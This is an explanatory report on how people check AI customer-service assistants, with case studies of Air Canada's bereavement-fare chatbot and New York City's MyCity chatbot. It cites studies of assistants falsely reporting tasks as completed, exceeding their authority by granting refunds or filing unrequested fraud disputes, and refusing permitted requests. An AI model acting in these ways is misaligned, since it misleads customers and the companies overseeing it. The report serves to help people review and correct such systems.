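# Human review of AI customer-service assistants: checking sources, limits, handoffs and samples of answers

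## How an AI support assistant answers, and four places a person can check it

An AI customer-service assistant is a program that answers customers' questions. Many can also act for customers, for example by looking up an order, registering a return or replacing a bank card. Older assistants chose among scripted replies. Most newer ones use a large language model, which writes a new reply each time, so they can answer questions that nobody planned for but can also make unexpected mistakes. In this report, "assistant" means the whole system that customers deal with, whatever model or script it uses.

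Airlines, banks, shops and governments use AI support assistants to handle more customer conversations than any staff could read in full. People can still check the work at four points: the documents an assistant draws on, the limits on what it may say and do, the conversations it passes to staff, and a sample of the answers already sent. The mistakes each check can catch depend on how the assistant produces an answer.

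### One question, from document to log

A fictional online shoe shop's returns page allows returns within 30 days of delivery, or 60 for members of its loyalty scheme. A notice from last winter, which nobody took down, gives every customer 60 days. A customer types, "Can I return this after 40 days?"

An AI support assistant may draw on existing help pages, product sheets, internal procedures, past conversations and replies that staff wrote in advance for particular questions, which add up to a lot of text. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a simulated bank with 698 support documents, and the average customer request drew on nearly 19 of them.

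Software processes the question before any model writes a reply. Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine™*, a vendor's description of its own commercial assistant, lists the steps in order. The system filters out questions it should not answer, rewords the rest so that a search will find more, and checks whether a preset reply or a fixed procedure applies. The next step, retrieval, finds passages in the company's documents and gives them to the model with the customer's question. A newer product page, Fin's *AI engineered for precision, speed, and reliability*, adds a step that scores each passage and ranks outdated ones lower. This may exclude the winter notice, but if the notice has no date, the ranking may have no way to identify it as outdated.

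The model also gets written instructions and a set of tools, which are functions in the company's own software that the model can call, such as one that registers a return. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes what the model gets at the digital bank Nubank: general instructions, step-by-step routines adapted from the procedures that human staff follow, reply templates, tool descriptions, and a running note of what the conversation has established so far. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes a fair example of instructions for handling returns, written for a simulated shop. The assistant must list the details of a return and get an explicit yes before registering it, deny requests that break the policy, and transfer the customer to a person only when the request is outside what it can do.

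Written rules like these hold only as far as the model follows them. A limit built into a tool is firmer because the tool enforces it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates companies with both kinds of limit. If the model tries to use a payment method missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. The airline's baggage allowances, however, appear only in the policy text, so the model enters how many bags to charge for and the tool accepts the number. For the shoe shop, it matters a lot whether the return function itself blocks a non-member on day 40 or only a sentence in the instructions forbids the return.

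Before writing its reply, the model should look up the order, count 40 days since delivery, and check whether the customer is a member, then answer yes or no accordingly. An answer is called grounded if the retrieved passages support every claim in it, and Intercom describes checking for this before a reply is sent. This check can still pass a wrong answer, such as "Yes, everyone has 60 days," because the winter notice supports it.

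If the draft passes, the customer receives it. If it fails, the assistant may ask the customer to clarify or transfer the conversation to a member of staff, which is called a handoff or escalation. The handoff trigger is the rule, model or customer request that causes the transfer. At Nubank, triggers include a situation outside the routines, a failure to fetch the necessary data, and low confidence in the proposed reply. Staff there receive the conversation with its full context. The system also keeps a log. Nubank's log records every tool call with its inputs, outputs, delays and errors, and masks the sensitive fields.

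### Where the reviewers sit

| Review | What the person does | Place on the path | What they have in front of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source review | Checks the documents and scripted texts the assistant answers from | Before any question arrives | The returns page, the winter notice, the preset replies |
| Boundary review | Checks the rules on what the assistant may answer, promise and do, and tests whether it keeps to them | At the instructions and tools, before launch and after changes | The written rules, the tools' permissions, replies to test questions |
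| Handoff review | Resolves the conversations handed over and records why the assistant could not | At the transfer to staff | The conversation so far, the order, a waiting customer |
| Sampling review | Reads a selection of answers after customers have received them | At the log | Past answers, ideally with the retrieved passages and tool calls |

Reviewers sometimes need more information than they have in front of them. Someone comparing the returns page with the winter notice can see that they disagree, but needs another source to know which one is in force. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a test environment for building assistants, deliberately includes this problem. Some points appear in several versions in the company's records, and only a simulated insider can settle which is current. Sampling has a similar weakness. A reviewer who has only the chat text can tell that "everyone has 60 days" is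 wrong, but also needs the retrieved passages to learn that the error came from the winter notice.

Reviewers need to stop or correct individual bad answers and also find causes that would produce many of them. It is easy to do one and believe you have done both. Suppose 200 customers a day ask the shoe shop about late returns, and the winter notice makes a quarter of the replies wrong. If a clerk corrects one of those replies, 49 other customers are still misinformed that day. Deleting the notice prevents it from causing more wrong replies, but doesn't help the customers it has already misled.

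Source review and boundary review deal almost entirely with the causes of errors. Handoff review repairs the individual case, and reveals a cause only if the person writes down a reason and somebody acts on it. Sampling review comes too late to stop an answer, but it can lead to a correction and, with a good log, to a cause. Gupta and colleagues describe this kind of tracing in their testing before release. When an evaluation shows that the assistant left out an address check, the team finds the part of the instructions responsible, changes only that part, and tests again.

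### The ways an answer goes wrong

The failures below differ mainly in where the fault lies, and so in who is placed to find it.

*Wrong or contradictory source.* One of the company's own pages is out of date or mistaken, or two of them disagree. The winter notice is an example. The model can then misinform the customer even if it does everything right.

*Sound source, wrong conclusion.* The documents contain the right answer, but the reply differs from it, as when the assistant gives a non-member the 60 days meant for members. Either the search missed the relevant passage or the model had it and misapplied it. Shi and colleagues separated these causes by giving models from early 2026 exactly the documents each banking task required. Average success rose from 19% with the best search method to 32%, so about two thirds of attempts failed even with the right documents. The best model has since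 reached 51.3% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a running leaderboard for the same test. Sierra, the company behind the test, reports in its update *τ-knowledge* that leading models score above 80% on its older retail, airline and telecom tasks. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, also misused information it already had, and *Aegis* (2025) attributed 88% of its failures in a retail test to this.

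An assistant may give an answer that nothing in the documents or the customer's records supports. Asked whether shoes worn outdoors still qualify for a return, it may make up a plausible rule if it has no passage on the subject. It may also claim to have done something it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In the domains where only the assistant could act on the records, it reported success when the records showed otherwise in 44% to 52% of all failures. The share was 3% in a domain where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

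A customer who is wrongly told "your return is registered" has no reason to complain until the refund fails to appear. Such a reply is an unflagged error, meaning a wrong answer that sets off no handoff trigger and draws no complaint at the time. Any of the causes listed here can produce unflagged errors, and people who review only handoffs will not see them.

*The assistant may promise or do something beyond its authority.* It may offer the day-40 customer a refund as a goodwill gesture, or register a return that the rules forbid. It can also overstep by doing more than it was asked. Sierra describes models that replace a card correctly and then file a fraud dispute that nobody requested.

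What an assistant does can also differ from what it tells the customer. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, scored the two separately in simulated airline and retail conversations. Depending on the model and the setting, between 27% and 78% of the conversations that the standard test counted as successes contained some violation, such as a broken rule, a misstated policy or an unanswered customer question. A language model did most of the scoring, so the exact shares should be treated with some caution. Even at 27%, a correct entry in the order database is weak evidence that the assistant told the customer the correct rule.

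In a *needless refusal*, the assistant declines something the rules allow, such as by telling a loyalty member on day 40 that it cannot discuss returns. This looks prudent and probably attracts less attention than a false promise, because the company doesn't have to pay a refund. It is not rare. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of personal assistants rather than customer-service ones, unsupported restrictions that the models imposed on themselves made up 18.9% of the classified failures.

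An assistant may hand customers over to a person too late, too often or not at all. A customer may exchange ten messages without progress before reaching a person, or find no way to reach one. Handing over too often fills the staff's queue with questions the assistant could have settled. *PRISM* (2026), which draws on 35 company assistants, lists skipping the self-service steps and sending the customer straight to a human as a recurring fault.

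### Why staff do not read every answer first

A person could in principle approve each answer before it goes out, and would then see every failure in the list. At one minute per answer, reviewing 10,000 answers a day would take about 167 staff hours, or 21 people reading for eight hours without a break. One minute is enough to read a reply about returns, but hardly enough to open the order and the policy as well. At three minutes per answer, the work would take 500 hours a day and 63 people.

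Questions also arrive unevenly. If 1,500 come in during the busiest hour, 25 reviewers must work that whole hour to keep pace at a minute per answer, and every customer must wait for a reviewer. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, the company pays for 100 minutes of reading per error found, assuming the reviewer still notices it after dozens of correct replies in a row. Prior approval may still be practical for a small shop with 50 answers a day, or for the few replies that commit a large sum of money.

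Some form of human checking is nevertheless common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build AI agents, systems in which a model works through several steps with tools. The survey ran from July to October 2025, and its main results cover 86 systems in production or in a pilot. Of the teams that answered the question about quality checks, 74% used human checking, 52% used a model grader (a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria), and 39% used both. In addition, 42% used fixed rules, such as automatic checks of format or of domain-specific conditions.

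The 74% is 23 of the 31 teams that answered the question. A team counted if it used expert review, manual checks of citations, feedback from crowds of reviewers, or deliberate attempts to make the system fail, so the figure is not the share of companies where a person approves each answer. About 40% of the systems surveyed served outside customers, and slightly more than half served a company's own employees, who usually have an expert close at hand.

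The same survey found that in 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a human intervenes. The questionnaire asked about input from the system's user, who for a support assistant is the customer, so this figure doesn't measure how often staff intervene. An assistant that stops after four steps to ask the customer for an order number would count, even if no staff were involved.

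Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, and every team that used a model grader also used human review. The grader gave each answer a confidence score. Experts reviewed the low-scoring answers, and people read a random share of the high-scoring ones. This focuses experts' limited time on the answers that seem most likely to be wrong. But graders make mistakes, and a wrong answer with a high score is read only if it falls in the random sample. If staff read 1% of the high-scoring answers, about 99% of the wrong ones among them will go unread.

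## Air Canada's bereavement fares: two company texts that disagreed

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare by sending in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page with a policy that did not allow claims after travel. Both texts appear in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

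Moffatt bought the outward flight for $794.98 and, five days later, the return flight for $845.38 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). An Air Canada employee had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way over the phone, but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming the fare after travel. Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17, well within the 90 days, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. On February 5, 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later, a representative admitted that the reply contained "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

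The airline still did not pay. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

### Script or invention

The tribunal's decision doesn't support the claim, made in many retellings, that an AI made up the 90-day rule. *Courts to Companies* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, calls the policy "fabricated" and discusses the case under the heading of AI hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model generates. But Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal ruled without any. An airline spokesperson later said that the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities … became available", according to *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine.

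Most likely, a person wrote the reply in advance, perhaps when the airline's rule was different. If so, every customer who triggered that reply got the same wrong rule, and anyone at the airline could have read it before the first customer did. Checking documents can't catch a rule that a model invents during a conversation, because no document contains it.

Old scripts can also survive inside newer assistants. In early 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths complained that its assistant, Olive, had talked to them about its mother. Woolworths said a team member had written several responses about birthdays years earlier, and that it had removed them after the complaints (RNZ, 2026). Olive now runs on a large language model, but an article from the University of Sydney (2026) suggests that a customer who typed something resembling a birthdate triggered a "fun fact"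 from an older set of scripted replies. Olive's replies did little harm, but Woolworths and Air Canada both learned about the problems in their own text from customers.

### Who had to check

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

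The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate. In practice, this makes the company responsible for comparing the two texts.

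The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The standard is reasonable care, so an honest mistake does not automatically make a company liable. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, regrets that the decision gives so little information about why the airline was negligent, and suggests that Air Canada might have defended itself by explaining how it trained and tested the chatbot. Dated records of who checked which text would presumably help a company make that defence, but Air Canada offered no such evidence.

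A small-claims decision carries limited legal weight, but lawyers elsewhere still start from it, as Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, do for South Africa. Later rulings mostly concern public chatbots and search engines, where the person harmed was often not a customer:

- **Hamburg.** A court held the operator of the Grok chatbot liable for a false public statement that a German association received government funding, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).
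- **Munich.** In June 2026 a court held Google liable for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, because they are Google's own words, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, reported. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users could check the sources, much as Air Canada had, and the court rejected this too, according to Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*. Google is contesting the ruling, as So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reported.
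- **United States.** In July 2026 Google failed to get a suit over false AI statements about the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The case can go ahead, but the ruling does not decide who is right.
- **Hangzhou.** In January 2026 a Chinese court ruled for the company. A chatbot had invented a university campus and promised the user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan, and the court held that an AI cannot make a binding offer, as City News Service reported. The law firm Gowling WLG describes the court's test as fault-based, and the judgment is final.

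The Hangzhou ruling should probably not reassure an airline or shop much, because the user in that case had asked a general chatbot about an institution that the chatbot's company didn't run. Moffatt asked Air Canada about its own fares, and the airline could easily have got those facts right.

Since January 1, 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as the law firm Baker Botts explains. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no case in which this defence had worked and gave Air Canada as an example of an attempt. The committee quoted a news report in which the airline calls the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but in the decision those words are Rivers's summary of what the airline's argument amounted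 to. A customer must still prove every element of a claim.

### Why reading each text is not enough

An editor who read Air Canada's customer texts one at a time, without knowing the fare rule, would approve both the 90-day reply and the bereavement page. The reply is clear and polite, sets a deadline, and names the form to fill in. The page is also clear. The problem is visible only when someone reads the two together.

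Comparing every text with every other becomes impractical as a collection grows. A collection of *n* texts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 2,000 texts make 1,999,000 pairs. At one minute per pair, checking them all would take about 33,000 hours, or nearly 20 years of full-time work.

A reviewer can reduce the number of comparisons in two ways. If the company keeps one authoritative version of each rule, the reviewer can compare each text with that version, which takes 2,000 comparisons instead of two million. This only works if somebody maintains the authoritative version. The reviewer can also sort the texts by subject and compare only within each group. A hundred groups of 20 texts make 19,000 pairs, or a little over 300 hours at a minute each, but the reviewer will miss a refund deadline that appears on a page about baggage. Source review uses both methods, together with software that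 suggests which texts to compare.

### How source review works

The review starts with a list of every text the assistant can answer from: public pages, internal procedures, preset replies and scripted small talk. Preset replies are easy to forget because the people who maintain the website may not know they exist. The list should give each text's location and subject, and the products, regions and customers it covers.

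Each text then needs an expiry date and a named owner who knows which rule is in force, such as a fares manager. If the owner doesn't renew the text by that date, it is removed from the assistant's collection.

Expiry dates matter because models tend to follow outdated documents. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They took questions that a model had answered correctly on its own and asked them again with one outdated document attached. In a test with about 50 questions per model, a Qwen model then got 37% wrong and a Llama model 30%. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document, the shares rose to 75% and 66%. GPT-5.5 answered most questions correctly on its own, but with an outdated document attached, it got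 74 of the 83 medical questions it had previously answered correctly wrong.

A support assistant is probably in a worse position than these models. Companies usually instruct it to follow their documents, and it has little other information about a particular shop's return rules to check them against.

The same researchers also tested what kind of date helps. They showed models an old document and changed only the date the question was asked, so that the guidance was valid in one version and out of date in the other. The models mostly failed to adjust. When the prompt stated when the guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model did so in 47, or in all 50 when the date was in a small table. A "last updated" line is therefore a weak safeguard. It is better to write the end date into the text, as in "This offer covers orders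 placed before February 1, 2026," and to make sure the assistant knows today's date.

Search software that favours newer documents helps less. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, it cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The gain was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could make the outdated document rank higher.

### Finding the texts that disagree

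An assistant may not notice contradictions that it should ask staff about. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from 2025 on 309 questions whose supporting documents contradicted each other. The best model recognised the conflict in 44.3% of cases, and GPT-4.1 in 18.5%. All 13 did better on questions that came with explicit instructions for handling conflicting or missing evidence. The researchers had not assigned those instructions at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways, but such an instruction is easy to add. Today's models may do better, though a company would still be relying on the assistant to notice the problem while a customer waits.

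In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) observed that people, by contrast, are generally good at judging whether two statements conflict but struggle to find the second statement. They built a tool that searches all of Wikipedia for possible contradictions and shows them to a person with an explanation. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors spent half an hour on one article with the tool and half an hour on another without it, where they could use search engines and chatbots. The editors found 64.7% more contradictions with the tool.

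People still needed to check the tool's suggestions. It flagged 44 facts in a random sample of 700, and people confirmed only 23 of them, so an estimated 3.3% of Wikipedia facts, at least, contradict another fact. But *LegalWiz* (2025) cites earlier work in which trained annotators missed many contradictions in long documents.

A company can run such a search whenever somebody adds a document. Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system that splits each new document into passages and finds similar passages in other documents. A language model then judges whether each pair conflicts. If it finds a conflict, the system holds back the new passage until a person chooses the old one, the new one or both, or writes a replacement.

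The researchers' test collection had 860 passages, which could form about 369,000 pairs. The similarity search cut these to 617 for the model to judge. The model flagged 173 items for a person to review, and only 7 were false alarms. At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 14 hours. The researchers had deliberately filled the collection with contradictions, so an ordinary set of help pages should produce fewer flags.

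The model caught 78.7% of the conflicting pairs it checked. The pairs it missed were typically identical except for one name or number, and the model detected the difference but classed it as unimportant. In customer service, such a difference often matters, such as whether a customer has 30 days or 60 to apply, or must apply before travel or after. Numbers also made up more than half of the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues catalogued in Wikipedia. On 190 real Wikipedia contradictions in different wording, the search and the model together would have caught 59.5%. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A current one may do better, but a company should probably still keep a separate list of every deadline, fee and limit in its texts and have a person compare the entries. The system also skips pairs within the same file, so it would miss contradictions within a long policy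 document.

Zahweh and colleagues also found that the check cut the share of affected questions for which an altered passage reached the answering model from 85% to 18%. They simulated a reviewer who always chose correctly, so a real one would do somewhat worse. The model seldom repeated the altered fact, which was often implausible. More often it declined to answer. In one setup, contradictory documents raised refusals from 32% to 42.5%. Conflicting texts can therefore cause needless refusals as well as wrong answers.

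The last part of source review takes place whenever a policy changes. Before the new rule takes effect, its owner finds every text about it, including preset replies, and updates or removes each one. Someone then asks the assistant about the rule in several ways. For Air Canada, one question should have been "I have already flown. Can I still claim the bereavement fare?" Such questions may also reveal errors that correct documents do not prevent, such as the wrong conclusions New York City's MyCity chatbot gave or the device rule Cursor's assistant invented.

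### What source review costs

The staff time needed depends mainly on how many texts the company has and how often its rules change. Suppose a company has 2,000 texts. If owners reread each one twice a year at five minutes a reading, that takes 333 hours. If the company changes 150 rules a year, and each change means checking eight texts for ten minutes each, that adds 200 hours. Checking 500 suspected conflicts at six minutes each would add 50 hours. The total would be 583 hours a year, or about a third of one full-time job.

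Source review would take 583 hours a year whether the assistant gave 10,000 or 100,000 answers a day, as long as the documents stayed the same. At 10,000 answers a day, reading every answer from three and a half days would also take 583 hours.

Growth adds work when it brings new products, languages or regions. Translating all 2,000 texts into a second language roughly doubles the reading and raises the number of possible pairs from two million to eight million. New regions can be harder still, because their rules may differ for good reasons. Conflict-finding software will flag those differences as conflicts unless each text states where it applies.

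Avoiding legal awards may not save enough to cover the cost of the work. At $40 an hour, 583 hours cost about $23,000, as much as the damages in 36 cases like Moffatt's, and few customers would pursue a fare refund for 15 months. But the awards don't include the staff time spent on disputes or the losses of customers who believed a wrong answer and never complained.

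## New York City's MyCity chatbot: official sources, unlawful advice

On October 16, 2023, New York City launched a chatbot that answered business owners' questions from more than 2,000 of the city's own web pages. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the event, Mayor Eric Adams said that a chatbot that searched the whole internet would pick up misinformation. He argued that this one's answers would be accurate because the city had limited it to "what we know is accurate information".

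In March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, told a panel that an error like Air Canada's "can't happen to government", according to The Markup's later article *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*. On March 29, the news outlet published its own tests of the chatbot in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2024). In response to its questions, the chatbot said that employers can take a cut of their workers' tips, that a restaurant can refuse cash, and that landlords do not have to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, a form of rental assistance.

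All three answers were wrong. Tips belong to the worker, and a 2020 city law requires businesses to accept cash. Landlords must accept vouchers, except in small buildings where they or their family live. The chatbot once gave a reporter the right answer about vouchers, but it gave the wrong answer to all ten staff members who asked the same question.

The city kept the chatbot running and strengthened the warning on its page. That week the chatbot still gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, although the wage had risen to $16 in January (Allen, 2024, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*). In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot from business questions to city services in general.

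In early 2026 the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. Building its foundations reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and the cost of running it is unclear.

### A correct passage and a wrong conclusion

Wilkins quotes the chatbot's answer about tips in *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*. The chatbot cited the city's information on payroll and tip reporting, under which employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them all to their employer, and the employer must report them in turn. It then concluded that "therefore" an employer may take a portion of the tips.

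The cited rule is about tax. Tips are taxable income, as the IRS's *Tip recordkeeping and reporting* explains, so the authorities need to know how much a worker received. Reporting tips doesn't give an employer any right to them. Under both federal and New York law, tips belong to the employee, according to Nolo's *New York Laws for Tipped Employees*. Employers can sometimes count tips toward the minimum wage they owe, but that doesn't entitle them to a share.

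The model made the mistake during the conversation, when it drew a wrong conclusion from the tip-reporting page. A reviewer comparing that page with the tax rules would correctly approve it. Searching for contradictory documents, which could have exposed Air Canada's error, wouldn't help either, because a page about reporting tips and a page about who owns them can both be true.

Checking the answer against its source could have caught the error, but only if each claim was tested separately. The cited text supports the statements about reporting but not the one about taking a share. The answer would probably have passed a check limited to whether it cited a relevant official page.

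Source review could still have revealed gaps in the collection. In its reply to a later audit, published by the New York City Comptroller (2025), the city's technology office said the original material included guides to opening and operating small businesses and information on local taxes, registration, licensing and training. Such a collection may not have covered a landlord's duties to tenants. The correct rule on rental assistance was on the city's own website, as Quartz pointed out, but the chatbot may never have had that page. A reviewer should therefore also list likely customer questions that the documents don't cover.

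### Missing, not found or misread

An answer that goes beyond its sources can have three causes, and each needs a different repair. Someone with access to the documents and the log can usually tell them apart:

| Cause | What the reviewer finds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The needed passage is missing | A manual search of the collection turns up nothing on who owns tips | Add the passage, or have the assistant decline the question |
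| Retrieval fails to find it | The passage is in the collection, but the log shows that the model never received it | Change the search, or reword the page so that a search finds it |
| The model misreads what it has | The model received the passage and its answer contradicts it | Change the instructions or the model, or write a preset reply |

Neither Microsoft, whose software the chatbot ran on, nor City Hall answered Allen's questions about what was causing the errors, so outsiders can't tell which row the tips answer belongs in. If the model had only the passage on reporting, it should have replied that it had no information about who may keep tips. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls it an abstention failure when a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The outdated minimum wage may have a simpler explanation,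 such as an old page or old training data.

*Doctor-RAG* (2026) separates retrieval failures where a sensible search misses the evidence from those where the search was misdirected, for instance because the query was too vague. A vague search for "employer tips" could easily return a page about reporting.

Studies differ widely on how often retrieval or the model is at fault. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) attributed 32.5% of its system's errors to retrieval and 31.0% to the model, which gave a flawed answer despite having the right evidence. The other 36.5% came from the system's intermediate steps, such as filtering the evidence. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) examined a sample of 200 wrong answers. In 149 of them (74.5%), the first search had found no document with the supporting evidence. Another 4.5% came from how the system selected among the documents it had found, which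 leaves at most 21% for the model.

The mix of errors depends heavily on the questions. In *FAIR-RAG*, retrieval caused 47% of the errors on simple trivia, while more of the errors came from reasoning on questions that require combining several facts. A company needs to sort its assistant's errors before deciding whether to pay for better search or a better model. Test questions like these normally come with a document that answers them, so the figures are little help in estimating how often passages are missing, which may well be the most common problem for a new help site.

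The two studies used different systems and questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress. Evidence of progress is better for the whole task than for each cause. In Shi and colleagues' simulated bank, the best model now does clearly better than models from early 2026 did on average, even when the earlier models had exactly the right documents. Both searching and reading have probably improved, though part of the difference comes from comparing a best score with an average.

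Better models help least when the passage needed for an answer is missing. A current model would probably answer the tips question correctly without any document, because the rule is public law and many websites explain it. It can't answer a question about an online shop's returns policy that way, and the most it can do is detect that the policy is missing. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* includes a written instruction for this step, which tells a model to judge whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question and, if not, to state what is missing. For the tip-reporting passage, the correct output would have been "insufficient".

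The gap may be hard to recognise for the same reason the answer went wrong. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) traced which internal parts of a model influenced its answers. The question shaped how the model combined the evidence in correct answers, but the retrieved text dominated wrong ones through shorter, shallower paths. Nobody has published such an analysis of MyCity, but its answer about tips fits the pattern because it repeats a passage about tips and largely ignores the employer's question.

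### Testing with known answers

A known-answer test, part of boundary review, is a set of questions for which an expert writes down the correct answers before anyone asks the assistant. The test checks the finished answer, so it can catch an error whatever the cause.

For MyCity, an employment lawyer might start with the rules that employers break most often or that cost them most to break. For each rule, the lawyer would write a question, the facts a correct answer must contain, the statements that would make an answer wrong, and the official passage that supports the correct answer. For "Can I take a cut of my workers' tips?", a correct answer must say no and explain that tips belong to the employee. It may mention the minimum wage exception. A reply that tells the employer they can take a share fails, even if the rest of it is true. The set should also include questions that the documents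 can't answer, for which the chatbot should decline and name somebody who can help.

Other people should then reword the questions, because experts don't write like customers. In 2025 auditors asked the chatbot about "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got no useful answer. They got a detailed answer when they changed the ending to "5 year old kid", according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's* (2025) MyCity system. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" affected the replies. The auditors noted that this sensitivity to wording may disadvantage people who speak English as a second language.

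Testers also need to ask each question several times. If an assistant gets a question wrong in 30% of attempts, a tester who asks once has a 70% chance of missing the error. If the attempts are independent, that chance falls to about 17% after five attempts and about 3% after ten.

A city can afford this work. At half an hour each, 200 questions take experts 100 hours to write. Asking each question in three wordings, five times each, produces 3,000 answers, which take 50 hours to mark at a minute apiece. Someone should repeat the test whenever the documents, the instructions or the model change, but the questions, which take the most time, will already be written.

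Such a test would almost certainly have caught the errors about tips, cash and vouchers, because they concern basic rules in areas where the city expected questions or should have expected them. Rosalind Black, a housing director at the nonprofit Legal Services NYC, tried the chatbot after hearing from The Markup. She found that it also said landlords could lock out tenants and that there were no limits on rent. The city did test the chatbot in 2023, but it gave the auditors only a one-page summary, which was too vague to show whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

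A known-answer test covers only the questions its writers thought to ask. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, reported that the chatbot, when asked, said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rodent had nibbled, and recommended telling the customers. Few lawyers would have thought to include that question in a test. An assistant that scores 95% has answered 95% of the experts' questions correctly, but its score on customers' questions may be quite different. The score also becomes less informative if developers keep adjusting the assistant until it passes the same 200 questions, so they should keep some questions aside for later tests. Random samples of live answers can supply questions that the experts missed.

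### Learning from public use

Adams defended keeping the chatbot online, saying that with any technology "you need to put it into the real environment to iron out the ...". He had a point, since no test set would have contained every question New Yorkers went on to ask. But Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the approach "reckless and irresponsible".

The defence is weak for the errors that The Markup found. The city had advertised the chatbot as a source on complying with regulations, and it could have discovered without the public's help that the chatbot misstated well-known ones. Public use is also a poor way to find such errors, because people ask legal questions when they don't know the answers. They can notice a refusal or a reply about rat-bitten cheese much more easily than a plausible mistake about tips, so most mistakes like the one about tips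 will go unflagged.

The city could learn little about the chatbot's accuracy from its 2025 user feedback. In July and August, people asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 users rated an answer with a thumbs up or down, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The technology office reported negative feedback as about 2.25% of all responses, which counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors preferred to report it as 71% of ratings. Neither figure is an error rate, because annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating, and people who believed a wrong answer had no reason to complain.

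The office also reported that over 95% of the answers were accurate, which it had calculated from a count of recorded prompts. Using the number of questions asked instead, the auditors got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. They also doubted the underlying reports, which listed no inconsistent answers that month. When the auditors asked about a restaurant's trash, the chatbot first refused to answer, then gave a detailed reply when they repeated the question.

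That volume works out to about 35 questions a day, so the city hardly needed to rely on ratings. At three minutes each, a specialist could have checked every answer in under two hours a day. Public use improves an assistant only if someone who knows the rules reads the answers and fixes the causes of any errors. Smart Cities Dive reported that state auditors, in a follow-up to a 2023 audit, found that the technology office had still not finished its work on monitoring the accuracy of the city's AI tools.

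The city improved some answers after 2024, but it also seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. This may have replaced some false answers with needless refusals. In 2025, the office analyzed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23 of them, including one about who the mayor was.

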